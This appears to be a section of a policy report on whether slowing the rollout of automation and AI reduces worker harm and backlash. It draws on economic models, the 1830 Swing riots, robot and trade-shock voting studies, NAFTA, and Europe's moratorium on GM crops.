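Colombia originally planned a gradual reform. The government dropped the plan because it feared that firms would not believe in the later stages and so would not restructure, and that a change in the political climate would stop the process halfway. Neither problem arises in the model, where everyone expects the government to keep to the path it announces. The fear of being stopped halfway is a form of the rival claim that a slow schedule gives opponents time to block the remaining stages.

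### Why slowing may be efficient

Lehr and Restrepo's tax moves income from winners to losers, so someone who does not care about inequality could reject it. Beraja and Zorzi (2025), in *Inefficient Automation*, reach a similar policy without appealing to equality. They start with a displaced worker who has no savings and needs money most in the first years. She might gladly give up $130 in five years for $100 today. At 2 per cent interest, a firm values $100 today at about $110 in five years, so both would gain from a trade, but it never happens because she can't borrow. Firms invest in automation at the market interest rate and ignore how badly workers need early income, so they automate too fast. A tax that keeps wages up in the early years partly corrects this.

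In their calibrated model of the American economy, Beraja and Zorzi find that the best tax on automation starts at about 5 per cent, rises to around 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It lengthens the time automation takes to get halfway to its final level from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of consumption, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19 per cent and later generations 0.08 per cent. Overall welfare rises by 0.20 per cent. They calculate that giving workers in automated occupations the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $19,000 per worker.

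The size of the gain is uncertain. In the 2022 working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 per cent, twenty times the published figure. They report that the gain grows when the wage gap between automated and other occupations opens faster than it did after 1980, so their case for slowing down would be stronger for AI if AI displaces people faster than earlier automation did.

*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* also models the American economy, but finds that workers do best if the government lowers taxes on capital during the transition. Workers gain only 0.7 per cent of consumption, compared with 21.6 per cent for entrepreneurs. The two results can both hold, because this paper considers taxes on capital in general, whereas Lehr and Restrepo tax only the machines that replace people.

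### The retraining queue

Lehr and Restrepo believe that congestion, the added difficulty of retraining many people at once, is an important reason for going slowly, but they leave it out of their estimates. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, builds his model around it. He fixes the share of jobs that AI eventually takes over, at 35 per cent of the workforce in his main example, and varies only the speed. Displaced workers retrain, and each year some find new work while others give up permanently. When many workers are displaced at once, waiting becomes more discouraging. Retrained workers also push down wages as they crowd into the remaining occupations, which makes continuing to retrain less worthwhile.

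When adoption takes about 29 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, the share of the population in the labour force settles at 93.2 per cent. When it takes a little over four years, the share settles at 85.3 per cent. Firms displace the same number of people in both cases, but about one in five of them leaves work for good on the slow path, compared with about two in five on the fast one. Because fewer workers remain, wages end up higher on the fast path, at 85 per cent of their starting level compared with 80 per cent on the slow path. Faster adoption would therefore look better for workers if judged by average pay.

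At the speed Levy Yeyati finds best, adoption would take about 12 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level. He compares this with a market speed of about five years, which he chose as an illustration and did not estimate. His range from surveys of AI adoption is about 7 to 15 years, so by his figures the market might already be close to the best speed.

With better retraining, the best pace of adoption is faster. If displaced workers give up looking for work at a constant 5 per cent a year and 20 per cent a year find new work, one in five eventually drops out (5 ÷ 25). If 40 per cent a year find work, only one in nine does (5 ÷ 45). Faster adoption then does less lasting harm to workers and still brings the gains forward. Levy Yeyati therefore advises governments to build up retraining first and then let adoption accelerate. Capacity built before the peak of displacement, he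 argues, helps far more than capacity built in response to it. Beraja and Zorzi are less hopeful about retraining programmes and note that the results are often mixed. If governments can't improve retraining much, slow adoption is better in Levy Yeyati's model.

His central result depends on an assumption about how strongly a longer retraining queue discourages workers. In his equations, the same fraction of those waiting find work each year however many there are, so a surge of arrivals leaves each person's yearly chance unchanged and only makes more people quit. He leaves the cross-country test of this assumption to later work. He also acknowledges that his baseline omits the wage gains from higher output, so it gives an upper bound on the case for intervention.

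A companion paper divides the displaced workers by age. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, assumes that older workers retrain less successfully and give up sooner. The best speed parameter falls from about 0.35 when three-quarters of the displaced are young to about 0.24 when only a third are, which stretches the transition from roughly 13 years to 18. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.26 for the younger group, so the direction is more reliable than the numbers.)

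### Early evidence from AI

Direct evidence on how fast AI is displacing workers is still thin. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati cites an April 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis by Peng comparing Americans under 30 with those aged 31 to 50. Since generative AI began to spread, the gap between their unemployment rates has widened by about 0.6 percentage points, and the gap in their wages by 1.3 per cent, relative to pre-pandemic averages. Both gaps grew most in occupations where AI can substitute for people. That pattern suggests AI is a cause, though a general slowdown in hiring would also hit new entrants hardest. These changes are small compared with Levy Yeyati's fast path, on which firms displace almost 9 per cent of the workforce in the peak year.

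The age pattern is a problem for the other two models. Lehr and Restrepo assume that every new worker enters an undisrupted job, so a slow transition automatically protects the young in their model. But if AI takes over the tasks that firms give to beginners, new workers are hurt first. Asriyan and Reichardt (2026) add that junior work teaches the skills that better-paid jobs need, so automating it may disrupt learning. Among American telephone operators, by contrast, the harm fell on the women already in the job. Levy Yeyati thinks AI could hurt both groups, with the young losing jobs first and the old making up most of those who never return.

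### What slowness needs in order to work

In their main estimates, Lehr and Restrepo assume that workers leave a declining trade at the same rate whether or not their wages have fallen, and therefore that workers use any extra time to move. In practice, a tax on automation that props up wages in the trade also gives workers less reason to leave. When Lehr and Restrepo account for this, the best tax falls to zero sooner, and in some versions it becomes a subsidy for automation by 2020. Slowing adoption with no end date could therefore keep people in jobs that are going to disappear.

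Slowing adoption is also easier for a government than for a developer. A government that taxes automation can give the revenue back to households. A developer that limits access to its product and charges a higher price keeps the money. Limiting access may still protect some workers' wages, but the rest of the public pays more and gets nothing back. The developer also can't fund retraining on a national scale or stop a competitor from selling to the same customers.

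When workers use the extra time to leave the trade, slower adoption reduces their lost income as well as delaying it. The technology reaches the same final level, but fewer people are still in the trade when wages hit bottom. Under Lehr and Restrepo's tax, the incomes of routine workers fall by a little under 10 per cent instead of 12 per cent.

A worker living through that would still see her income fall by nearly a tenth, and could not know that it might have fallen further. All three models measure income, employment and welfare, but not anger. Modestly smaller losses might therefore leave hostility as high as before, especially if people react more to the threat to their trade than to the amount they lose.

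## Job loss, riots and votes

Some displaced workers rebel. English farm labourers burned barns and smashed machines in 1830, and in recent decades people exposed to robots or cheap imports have shifted towards parties and candidates further from the centre. It is much harder to tell whether they were reacting to the speed of the job losses or only to the number.

### The threshing machine

English labourers once threshed grain by hand, beating the crop in barns to separate the grain from its husk. They did this through the winter, when farms had little other work, and it supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but the early models were expensive and unreliable and spread slowly. After 1810 the machines became cheaper and more reliable, and more farmers bought them. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold,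 and water-powered ones about tenfold.

The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents in two years. Labourers set fires, attacked officials and sent farmers threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". In the second half of 1830 they attacked 514 threshing machines. The army suppressed the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

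Historians disagree about how much the machines contributed to the riots. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Irish immigration was pushing wages down, and enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farmland, had left many labourers with only their wages to live on. Joel Mokyr and colleagues argued in 2015 that other writers had greatly exaggerated the role of fear of machines.

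Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines were linked to riots in 9,674 English and Welsh parishes. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm that had one was for sale or to let. They added the machines listed in official farming surveys and compared the locations with records of the riots. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one recorded machine and 13.6 per cent in parishes with none.

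The true gap was probably wider, because most machines never appeared in the advertisements. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. Many parishes in the "no machine" group therefore had machines, which raises that group's riot rate.

### Soil as a natural experiment

A simple comparison like this can understate the machines' effect on riots, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying them. It can also overstate the effect, because something else about a parish, such as its poverty, may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil, which affected whether farmers bought machines but had nothing to do with the mood of the labourers.

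Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. In Britain, heavy clay soil holds water and makes wheat harder to grow, so farmers on heavy clay had less use for a machine. Because soil type is natural, comparing clay parishes with others is a little like comparing parishes that got machines by lottery. Economists call a factor like soil type an instrument.

Parishes with only heavy soil had, on average, 0.037 fewer recorded machines and 0.206 fewer riots than parishes with none. If the soil affected riots only through the machines, each machine accounts for 0.206 ÷ 0.037, or about 5.6 riots. Adjusting for other differences between parishes raises the estimate to between 6.4 and 6.6.

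Any such method assumes that soil affects riots only through machines, and this is its weak point. Clay parishes resembled the others in population density, occupations, spending on poor relief and the share of land under cereals, and they had about as much unrest before 1830, which supports the assumption. However, the bad harvest of 1830 may have hurt wheat parishes most, so soil could also have affected riots through the harvest. The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine also looks too large. Parishes averaged 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots, so the estimate implies that machines caused 0.40 riots per parish, more than actually happened. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a smaller and more plausible figure. The soil evidence gives good reason to believe that machines caused riots, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how many.

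### Forty-four years from invention to riot

The threshing machine is evidence against the idea that slow arrival prevents backlash. Meikle built it in 1786, 44 years before the riots of 1830, and it spread slowly for about the first 25 of those years. People did not get used to it in that time. Newspaper reports of arson and attacks on machines rose from about 1 per thousand parishes in the first decade of the century to 9 in the 1810s and 55 in the 1820s. Some of that rise may come from better newspaper coverage, and not every fire was about machines.

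The faster spread after 1810 may still have mattered. In *Rage against the machines*, a policy brief, Caprettini and Voth (2018) report that advertisements mentioning threshing machines surged after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. They warn that unrest becomes a serious risk when job losses are rapid and affect much of the workforce. But their data cannot show whether the speed mattered, or whether there were simply enough machines by 1830 to take away most of the winter's work. Their measure is the total number of machines recorded in a parish over three decades, so a machine from 1805 counts the same as one from 1828. Using the advertisement dates would not solve this, because they show when a farm came up for sale, not when the farmer bought the machine.

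Mechanisation also sped up as soldiers were returning from the wars. Parishes that had sent fewer men to fight had fewer riots, so part of the apparent effect of faster mechanisation may be due to more men looking for the same work.

Adoption that was slow nationally could still be sudden in a single village, just as AT&T's city-by-city conversion of its exchanges was sudden in each city. One threshing machine could do in weeks the work that had taken labourers months, and nearly nine in ten parishes with any recorded machine had exactly one. For the men who threshed there, the transition probably took one winter, although it took decades nationally.

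The link between machines and riots was weaker where there was other work nearby. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centres, at about 74 kilometres, and found the link only a third as strong in the nearer half as in the more distant half. The link was markedly stronger where more of the common land had been enclosed, since labourers there could no longer fall back on keeping a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because they are simple correlations. The soil method loses its statistical power when the sample is split.

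These findings do fit the economic case for going slowly, which assumes that workers use the extra time to move to other jobs. Labourers within reach of a factory town could do that. Those in remote parishes had decades to leave but few places nearby to go, and many were losing their common land in the same years. The 2018 brief also offers tentative evidence that machines provoked fewer riots in parishes with more generous poor relief. Voth drew the same lesson for modern policy, telling the American Economic Association in an interview that more technological change makes welfare systems more important.

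### Did the rioters slow the machines down?

If the riots delayed mechanisation, slow adoption was partly a result of backlash. Caprettini and Voth (2017), in *Rage Against the Machines*, the working paper behind the later article, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas where riots had occurred. According to the 2018 brief, farmers in those areas avoided installing new machines of all kinds, and patenting was higher the further a parish lay from the violence, a pattern that did not exist before 1830.

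The article published in 2020 no longer claims that the violence slowed adoption. The claim may have been dropped because the journal publishes short papers or because the evidence for it was weaker than the rest, so it is best treated as possible but unconfirmed. If it is right, the English regions with the slowest adoption in 1850 were slow partly because of the violence, which is reverse causation.

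### Robots and the radical right

Unlike farm labourers in 1830, who almost never had a vote, workers who lose jobs to machines today can vote, and most of the modern evidence on how they react comes from elections. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) uses surveys of how people voted in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

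The researchers estimated which occupations each person would probably have held before robots spread, based on characteristics such as education and on the kinds of work then available in the region. They did not rely on people's current jobs because robots might already have pushed some of them into other work. They combined these estimates with a score for how easily machines could do each occupation, then multiplied the result by the pace of robot adoption in that country and year. To check that national politics was not driving robot purchases, they predicted each country's adoption from adoption in other countries.

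People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, the researchers' employer. The gap is large given that such parties averaged only about 5 per cent support in the sample. It was wider where exposure was more unequal, reaching 6.5 points in the Nord region of France in 2002. More exposed people also viewed their economic situation less favourably, were less likely to have a permanent contract and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The link remained after the researchers allowed for opposition to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing social status.

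A vote for the radical right is an indirect sign of hostility to technology, since these parties seldom campaign against robots. Their voters may blame the government or immigrants without mentioning automation, so a company that polls people about its product could miss much of the political reaction to it. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggests that economic distress took this political form partly because trade unions declined. He and his two colleagues also describe automation as only one of several causes.

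Robots mostly threatened factory workers, but *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* finds that how vulnerable educated people feel to new technology also affects which party they prefer. It presents this as further evidence that technological change helps right-wing populists.

The robot measure rises with both the speed and the size of adoption, because a country that installs robots twice as fast over a given period also ends that period with twice as many new robots. It therefore doesn't show whether speed or size changed how people voted.

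### Imports from China

Job losses from imports are a useful stand-in for losses from machines because economists can measure them place by place. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, then grew much more slowly. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared American areas by how much their main industries had to compete with the new imports. They counted only the import growth that came from China's rising capacity to export, leaving out changes in what Americans wanted to buy.

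The table compares areas at the 75th percentile of exposure with areas at the 25th.

| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed areas |
|---|---|
| Fox News's share of the cable-news audience, 2004–2012 | about +5 points |
| Turnout among registered voters, 2002–2010 | +2.6 points |
| Campaign donations from left-leaning donors, 2002–2010 | +35% |
| Campaign donations from right-leaning donors, 2002–2010 | +23% |
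| Chance that a Republican wins the seat in the House of Representatives, 2002–2010 | +11.8 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2008 | +0.9 points |
| Republican share of the presidential vote, 2000–2016 | +1.0 point |

Several of these estimates are only marginally significant, and Autor and his co-authors call their evidence strong but not definitive. The Republican share of the House vote did not rise overall, but the party seems to have gained votes in closely fought districts, where a few points decide the seat. Majority-white counties became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while other counties became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both kinds of county.

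The most relevant finding for the question of delay is that the effect on House elections appeared only after the surge in imports was almost complete, in 2008. Exposure to the imports made no difference to Republican chances until 2010, and the effect then lasted until at least 2016. The shift towards Fox News came earlier, with four-fifths of the long-run change complete by 2008. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall studied elections up to 2008 and found that incumbents in exposed districts were no more likely to lose, although they did vote for more protectionist laws. Those results alone would have suggested that voters did not hold the job losses against politicians.

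It is unclear why the seats changed hands so late. The 2010 election followed a financial crisis and brought in many candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. The crisis may have led people to vote on an old grievance, as the bad harvest may have led people to riot over one in 1830. It may also have hit the exposed districts harder for reasons unrelated to imports, in which case the recession caused some of the effect attributed to imports.

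Import competition is an imperfect proxy for new technology. Autor and colleagues point out that job losses from trade are concentrated in factory towns, whereas technology has also disrupted office work in rich cities. Colantone adds that cheap imports led whole industrial districts to decline, while firms that buy robots tend to grow, creating money that could compensate people who lose out. Trade may therefore provoke more anger per lost job than automation.

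### Phasing in the losses

Two trade agreements tried to limit the harm from import competition by phasing it in over many years. For decades rich countries had used quotas to limit imports of clothing and textiles from poorer ones. Under the Agreement on Textiles and Clothing, which took effect in 1995, they promised to free this trade in four steps, covering 16 per cent of imports in 1995, 17 per cent in 1998, 18 per cent in 2002 and the remaining 49 per cent on 1 January 2005. Each importing country chose which goods to free at each step, and mostly began with goods whose quotas were not actually limiting imports. As a result, most of the new competition arrived at the end, even though the schedule was gradual.

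Chinese clothing exports then surged, and by the end of 2005 both the European Union and the United States had negotiated new limits on them. The US limits lasted until the end of 2008. Ten years of warning had not prevented a demand for protection, which suggests that the schedule mainly postponed the hostility. This evidence is limited, though. China joined the World Trade Organization only in December 2001, so the competition was much tougher than governments had expected in 1995, and no similar industry lost its quotas all at once for comparison. A smoother schedule might also have worked better.

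The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico, which took effect in 1994, was more gradual. It ended some tariffs at once and cut others in annual steps over as long as 15 years. Hakobyan and McLaren (2016), in *Looking for Local Labor Market Effects of NAFTA*, found that wages grew far more slowly for blue-collar workers in the industries and places most exposed to Mexican imports. Wage growth also slowed for service workers in those places. *The Impact of NAFTA on US Local Labor Market Employment* also found falling manufacturing employment and rising unemployment in exposed regions, with much larger job losses among women and non-white workers.

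Hakobyan and McLaren did find one benefit from advance notice. Workers began to adjust early in places where protection was due to fall but hadn't yet. Those who stayed seem to have earned more for a time, presumably because some of their competitors for jobs had already left. That fits Lehr and Restrepo's case for advance notice.

The warning had the opposite effect on politics. According to *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, which followed the same respondents from 1992 to 1994, people with protectionist views moved towards the Republicans while Congress was debating NAFTA and during the agreement's first year. The shift was larger among white people, especially men and those without a college degree, and among people with conservative views on social issues. Counties exposed to NAFTA had traditionally voted Democratic, but by 2000 most were voting Republican in House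 elections. Many of these voters reacted before most of the tariff cuts had reached them, so the phase-in can hardly have delayed their reaction.

Granulo and colleagues found a similar early reaction to other policies, but that resistance generally faded. Resistance lasted in the NAFTA counties, perhaps because the agreement led some voters to lose their jobs.

### Speed or size

None of these studies separates the speed of job loss from its size. Suppose that, among three equally large towns, town A loses 1,000 jobs in one year, town B loses 1,000 over ten years, and town C loses 100 in one year. Existing research mostly compares towns like A with towns like C and finds more anger in towns like A. Testing whether slower deployment reduces backlash would require comparing towns like A with towns like B.

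NAFTA offers perhaps the best material for such a comparison, because different industries lost their tariffs at different speeds. A researcher could compare counties that eventually lost the same amount of protection to see whether those on longer schedules turned against the Democrats less, or only later. But negotiators tended to give the longest schedules to the most politically sensitive goods, so the counties on those schedules may have been angrier from the start. The researcher would need to compare industries that were equally sensitive but received different schedules, and follow the votes for years after the last tariff ended.

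The best evidence so far for going slowly is indirect. Machines caused less violence in English parishes near factory towns, where labourers could find other work. A slower rollout could plausibly have the same effect if it gives people time to find other jobs and those jobs exist. The remote parishes are a reason to doubt that time is enough without the jobs.

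## Pauses and moratoria: genetically modified food and recombinant DNA

A moratorium halts an activity for a time, whereas the textile and NAFTA schedules phased in new competition. Scientists and governments have tried moratoria twice with genetic engineering, the direct alteration of an organism's genes. In 1974 biologists paused some of their own experiments for seven months, and the work then resumed with little lasting opposition. From about 1998 to 2004 the European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods. In 13 of its 15 member countries at the time, fewer people supported GM food in 2005 than in 1999.

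### Why Europe stopped

The first GM foods in British shops, a tomato paste and a cheese, caused little controversy in the mid-1990s, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. The paste was clearly labelled and cost less than its rivals. In 1996 American farmers began growing GM soya commercially, and exporters shipped it to Europe mixed with conventional soya. Manufacturers used soya in most processed food and at first did not label the GM ingredients, so shoppers could not avoid them.

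The timing was bad because in March 1996 British ministers had admitted that BSE, a fatal cattle disease, had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* attributes that decade's crisis of confidence to BSE, contaminated blood and other perceived failures of regulation.

Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said in June 1999 that they would block new GM approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing the products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003, alleging a halt that began in October 1998, as ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report* explains. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. According to the USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*,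 the panel ruled in 2006 that there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set the panel up, and that it had caused undue delay. According to a summary by InforMEA, a legal database, the panel considered the halt general because it covered every pending application, and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it.

European officials used the pause to write the 2001 directive on step-by-step release of GM organisms, set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, and, in 2003, require labels on all food made from GM plants, even where no trace of the modification remained. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a GM sweetcorn for import.

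Almost nothing changed for shoppers. By late 2006 the EU had decided ten applications and was reviewing more than 30, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. The EU eventually cleared over 60 GM crops for import as food or feed, yet *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* notes that shops in most EU countries sell almost no labelled GM food. Retailers had little reason to stock products their customers distrusted, so people never got the everyday experience that, according to the rival claim, makes a technology acceptable.

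European farmers have grown few GM crops. According to *A Universally Acceptable View on the Adoption of Improved Plant Breeding Techniques*, the EU has authorised only two for growing, an insect-resistant maize in 1998 and an industrial potato in 2010. The potato's maker withdrew it after two seasons. In 2009 European farmers planted about 95,000 of the world's 134 million hectares of GM crops. By 2010 six countries had banned cultivation. A 2015 law let each EU government refuse a crop without scientific grounds, and 17 of the 28 did so.

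### Twenty years of polls

The European Commission has commissioned Eurobarometer surveys on biotechnology at intervals since 1991. Interviewers ask whether biotechnology will improve life over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reports that optimists fell from 50 per cent in 1991 to 41 per cent in 1999, while pessimists rose from 11 to 23 per cent. Optimists recovered to 52 per cent in 2005 and were at 53 per cent in 2010, though by then pessimists had risen again to 20 per cent.

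The researchers also calculate an index by subtracting the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists and dividing by the percentage who gave an opinion. In 2010, 7 per cent expected no effect, so the index was (53 − 20) ÷ (53 + 20 + 7), or 41 on a scale from −100 to 100. From 1996, interviewers also asked whether people agreed that GM food should be encouraged. The table shows both measures for five countries. The GM food figures exclude people who didn't know.

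| Country and measure | 1991 | 1993 | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, optimism index | 53 | 47 | 26 | 5 | 17 | 50 | 50 |
| UK, support for GM food (%) | – | – | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Spain, optimism index | 82 | 78 | 67 | 61 | 71 | 75 | 74 |
| Spain, support for GM food (%) | – | – | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| France, optimism index | 56 | 45 | 46 | 25 | 39 | 49 | 46 |
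| France, support for GM food (%) | – | – | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Germany, optimism index | 42 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 33 | 12 |
| Germany, support for GM food (%) | – | – | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Greece, optimism index | 70 | 47 | 22 | −33 | 12 | 19 | 35 |
| Greece, support for GM food (%) | – | – | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |

Between 1996 and 1999, support for GM food fell in 13 of the 15 countries. Most of that fall came before the five governments acted, so the moratorium was at least partly a response to hostility. From 1999 to 2002, with approvals frozen, support rose in eight countries, fell in six and stayed level in France. From 2002 to 2005, as the EU wrote its new rules and restarted approvals, support again fell in 13 of the 15.

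The moratorium seems to have delayed public hostility more than reduced it. Hostility eased in about half of Europe while no new products were coming, then returned. But three surveys are weak evidence of a pattern, and there is no similar European country without a moratorium to compare. Gaskell and colleagues attribute the later fall in support to a loss of "risk tolerant" supporters, people who thought GM food was risky but worth it. They conclude that the new approval and labelling rules did little to calm the public.

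Across the whole EU, 27 per cent supported GM food in 2005 and 57 per cent opposed it. The figures for 2010 were 23 and 61. (The 2010 report's text repeats the 2005 figures, but its chart shows 23 and 61, and these fit its statement that opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one.)

The European Commission reports that its index of trust in the biotechnology industry rose 62 per cent between 1999 and 2010, and that trust in national regulators also grew. Support for GM food did not rise with it, although research on mining suggests that people are more accepting of an industry when they trust it and its regulators.

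The objection was specific to food. In 2005 Europeans thought gene therapy, which treats disease by altering a patient's genes, was risky but worth the risk. In 2010, 55 per cent supported an apple modified only with genes from apples or plants that could breed with them, while 33 per cent supported an apple modified with genes from other species. Belief that GM food was unsafe predicted opposition far better than doubts about its benefits, fairness or naturalness did.

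Familiarity did not increase support for GM food much either. In 2005, people who had heard of GM food supported it no more than people who hadn't, whereas people who had heard of gene therapy or nanotechnology viewed those technologies more favourably. Countries that grew GM crops tended to be more supportive in 2010, but Spain, the main grower, had the highest support in 1996, before it planted any, and its support then fell by 31 points. Growing GM maize for animal feed may do little to familiarise city dwellers with it.

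### Trial fields as targets

British ministers rejected calls for a formal moratorium in 1999 and instead began farm-scale evaluations, in which farmers grew GM crops beside conventional ones and ecologists counted the weeds, insects and other wildlife in each. The programme covered 258 sites in England between 2000 and 2002, and seed companies agreed not to sell GM crops for commercial growing in the meantime. It was close to a textbook staged deployment, with a decision to be made after the results came in.

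The government published the locations of the trials, and opponents went to the sites. On 26 July 1999, during an earlier round of trials, 30 Greenpeace activists, including the Labour peer Lord Melchett, cut down a field of GM maize in Norfolk. They were tried for criminal damage. The first jury could not agree on a verdict, and a second acquitted them. Newspapers reported 131 protests against GM in Britain from 1996 to 2016, and 303 arrests. Protesters damaged crops in 50 of the protests, mostly at night and unannounced.

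The press missed many attacks. The charity Sense About Science counted 52 attacks on the farm-scale evaluations and 28 on basic plant research between January 1999 and April 2003, Times Higher Education reported. In 90 per cent of the attacks on basic research, scientists had to write off the work, including a study of drought resistance for crops in sub-Saharan Africa. Almost half the institutes had received threats, and some scientists left the country.

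These trials support the rival claim for a reason its advocates seldom mention. A careful first stage is small and publicly known, so a few people can destroy it, which they could not do to a technology used on a million farms. Wider planting did not protect French growers, however. According to *The history of GM crops in Italy*, French farmers expanded GM maize from 493 hectares in 2005 to 21,200 in 2007, activists vandalised many of the fields, and parliament banned cultivation in 2014.

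Consultation also failed to protect a trial of genetically modified vines at Colmar in eastern France. Scientists let a stakeholder group that included opponents of GM guide the trial, but 65 activists uprooted the vines in August 2010. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* concludes that a small part of the public will always refuse such a dialogue. Only one of the 65 was a winegrower, so the stakeholder group may have persuaded its neighbours and lost the vines to outsiders.

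In October 2003, researchers reported that in the British trials GM beet and oilseed rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, while GM maize was better for many species (Times Higher Education, *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results*, 2003). Ministers approved one maize, Bayer's Chardon LL, in March 2004. Bayer abandoned it three weeks later, complaining that undecided rules on compensation and mixing would make a "five-year-old variety economically unviable", The Independent reported. Plant varieties date quickly, and this one had lost its value during the wait. The government then expected farmers to grow no GM crops for the "foreseeable future" (Times Higher Education, 2004).

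### The public debate that hardened people

While the ecologists were finishing their counts, the government held a national debate called GM Nation? in the summer of 2003. Its official purpose, quoted in Gaskell's *Science policy and society* (2004), was to tell ministers about public views "to inform decision making". Six regional events led to some 600 local meetings, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. The organisers also recruited ten "narrow-but-deep" discussion groups of people with little prior knowledge or involvement. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members explored the subject on their own in between.

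Just over half of the active participants did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The discussion groups were more doubtful than hostile, and preferred delay to a ban. But their views hardened over the fortnight as they became more worried about every major risk, though they also became more willing to accept medical benefits and benefits for poor countries. As they learned more, they became surer that nobody knew enough about long-term effects on health.

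This is the most direct evidence that time spent on consultation can raise hostility, but it has several weaknesses. Coghlan (2003), in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, reports that these groups had 77 people in total. There was no control group reading about something else, so any news during the fortnight could have had the same effect. Many participants relied on second-hand accounts, often from interested parties, and nobody followed up with them a year later. The result does show that giving people time to learn may not reassure them, although developers who blame opposition on ignorance often assume it will.

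The meetings are much poorer evidence of national opinion, because people with strong views were more likely to attend. Observers counted about five opponents for each supporter or neutral person. Between July and September 2003, MORI's *GM Food* surveyed 1,363 people chosen by quota to be representative of the country. It found 36 per cent opposed, 13 per cent in support and 39 per cent neither. If opponents in a population with those views were nine times as likely as everyone else to attend, meetings would have about five opponents for every other person (36 × 9 ÷ 64). In *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared the survey with over 36,000 of the feedback forms. They concluded that the forms were not fully representative and that much of the public was ambivalent.

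MORI's earlier polls add a surprise:

| Opinion of GM food, Britain (%) | Dec 1996 | June 1998 | Feb 2003 | June 2003 | July–Sept 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 31 | 22 | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Neither | 16 | 15 | 25 | 33 | 39 |
| Oppose | 50 | 58 | 56 | 46 | 36 |

Opposition to GM food in Britain fell by 10 points between February and late June 2003, when the debate was under way, and by another 10 by the survey that followed it. The lost opponents moved to "neither" or "don't know" rather than to support. Some of the change may come from how the polls were done, since MORI had worded the question differently before 2003 and the last poll asked it in a long interview about risks. Answers also depended on the wording. In the same interviews, 27 per cent called GM food acceptable, twice as many as said they supported it, while 40 per cent called it unacceptable. The debate does not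 seem to have hardened opinion in Britain as a whole, although it probably hardened the views of the people who took part.

It also raised an expectation that the government had not promised to meet. Many participants suspected that ministers had already made up their minds, and the Open University notes that nobody had agreed how the results would affect policy. Those are the conditions for the frustration effect. The government approved Chardon LL six months later, but Bayer withdrew the crop before anyone could see how participants would react to planting.

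### Fast and unlabelled in America

American regulators decided in 1992 that GM food needed no special label. Farmers planted herbicide-tolerant soya on 17 per cent of the country's soya land in 1997 and 68 per cent in 2001. Within a few years, most Americans were eating GM ingredients without having decided to. The United States had no moratorium and no crop destruction on the British scale.

Americans' opinions of GM food were less settled than their eating habits. In 2005 Americans rated GM food as much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did, according to Gaskell and colleagues, but Canadians' views were rather similar to Europeans'. Canada had adopted GM crops as early as the United States and didn't require labels either, so if speed and familiarity explained Americans' more favourable views, Canadians should have shared them. In 2016, twenty years after the first harvests,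 legislators in 25 American states were considering 70 bills on labelling GM food. This was a late reaction among legislators, though voters had rejected labelling whenever it was on a ballot.

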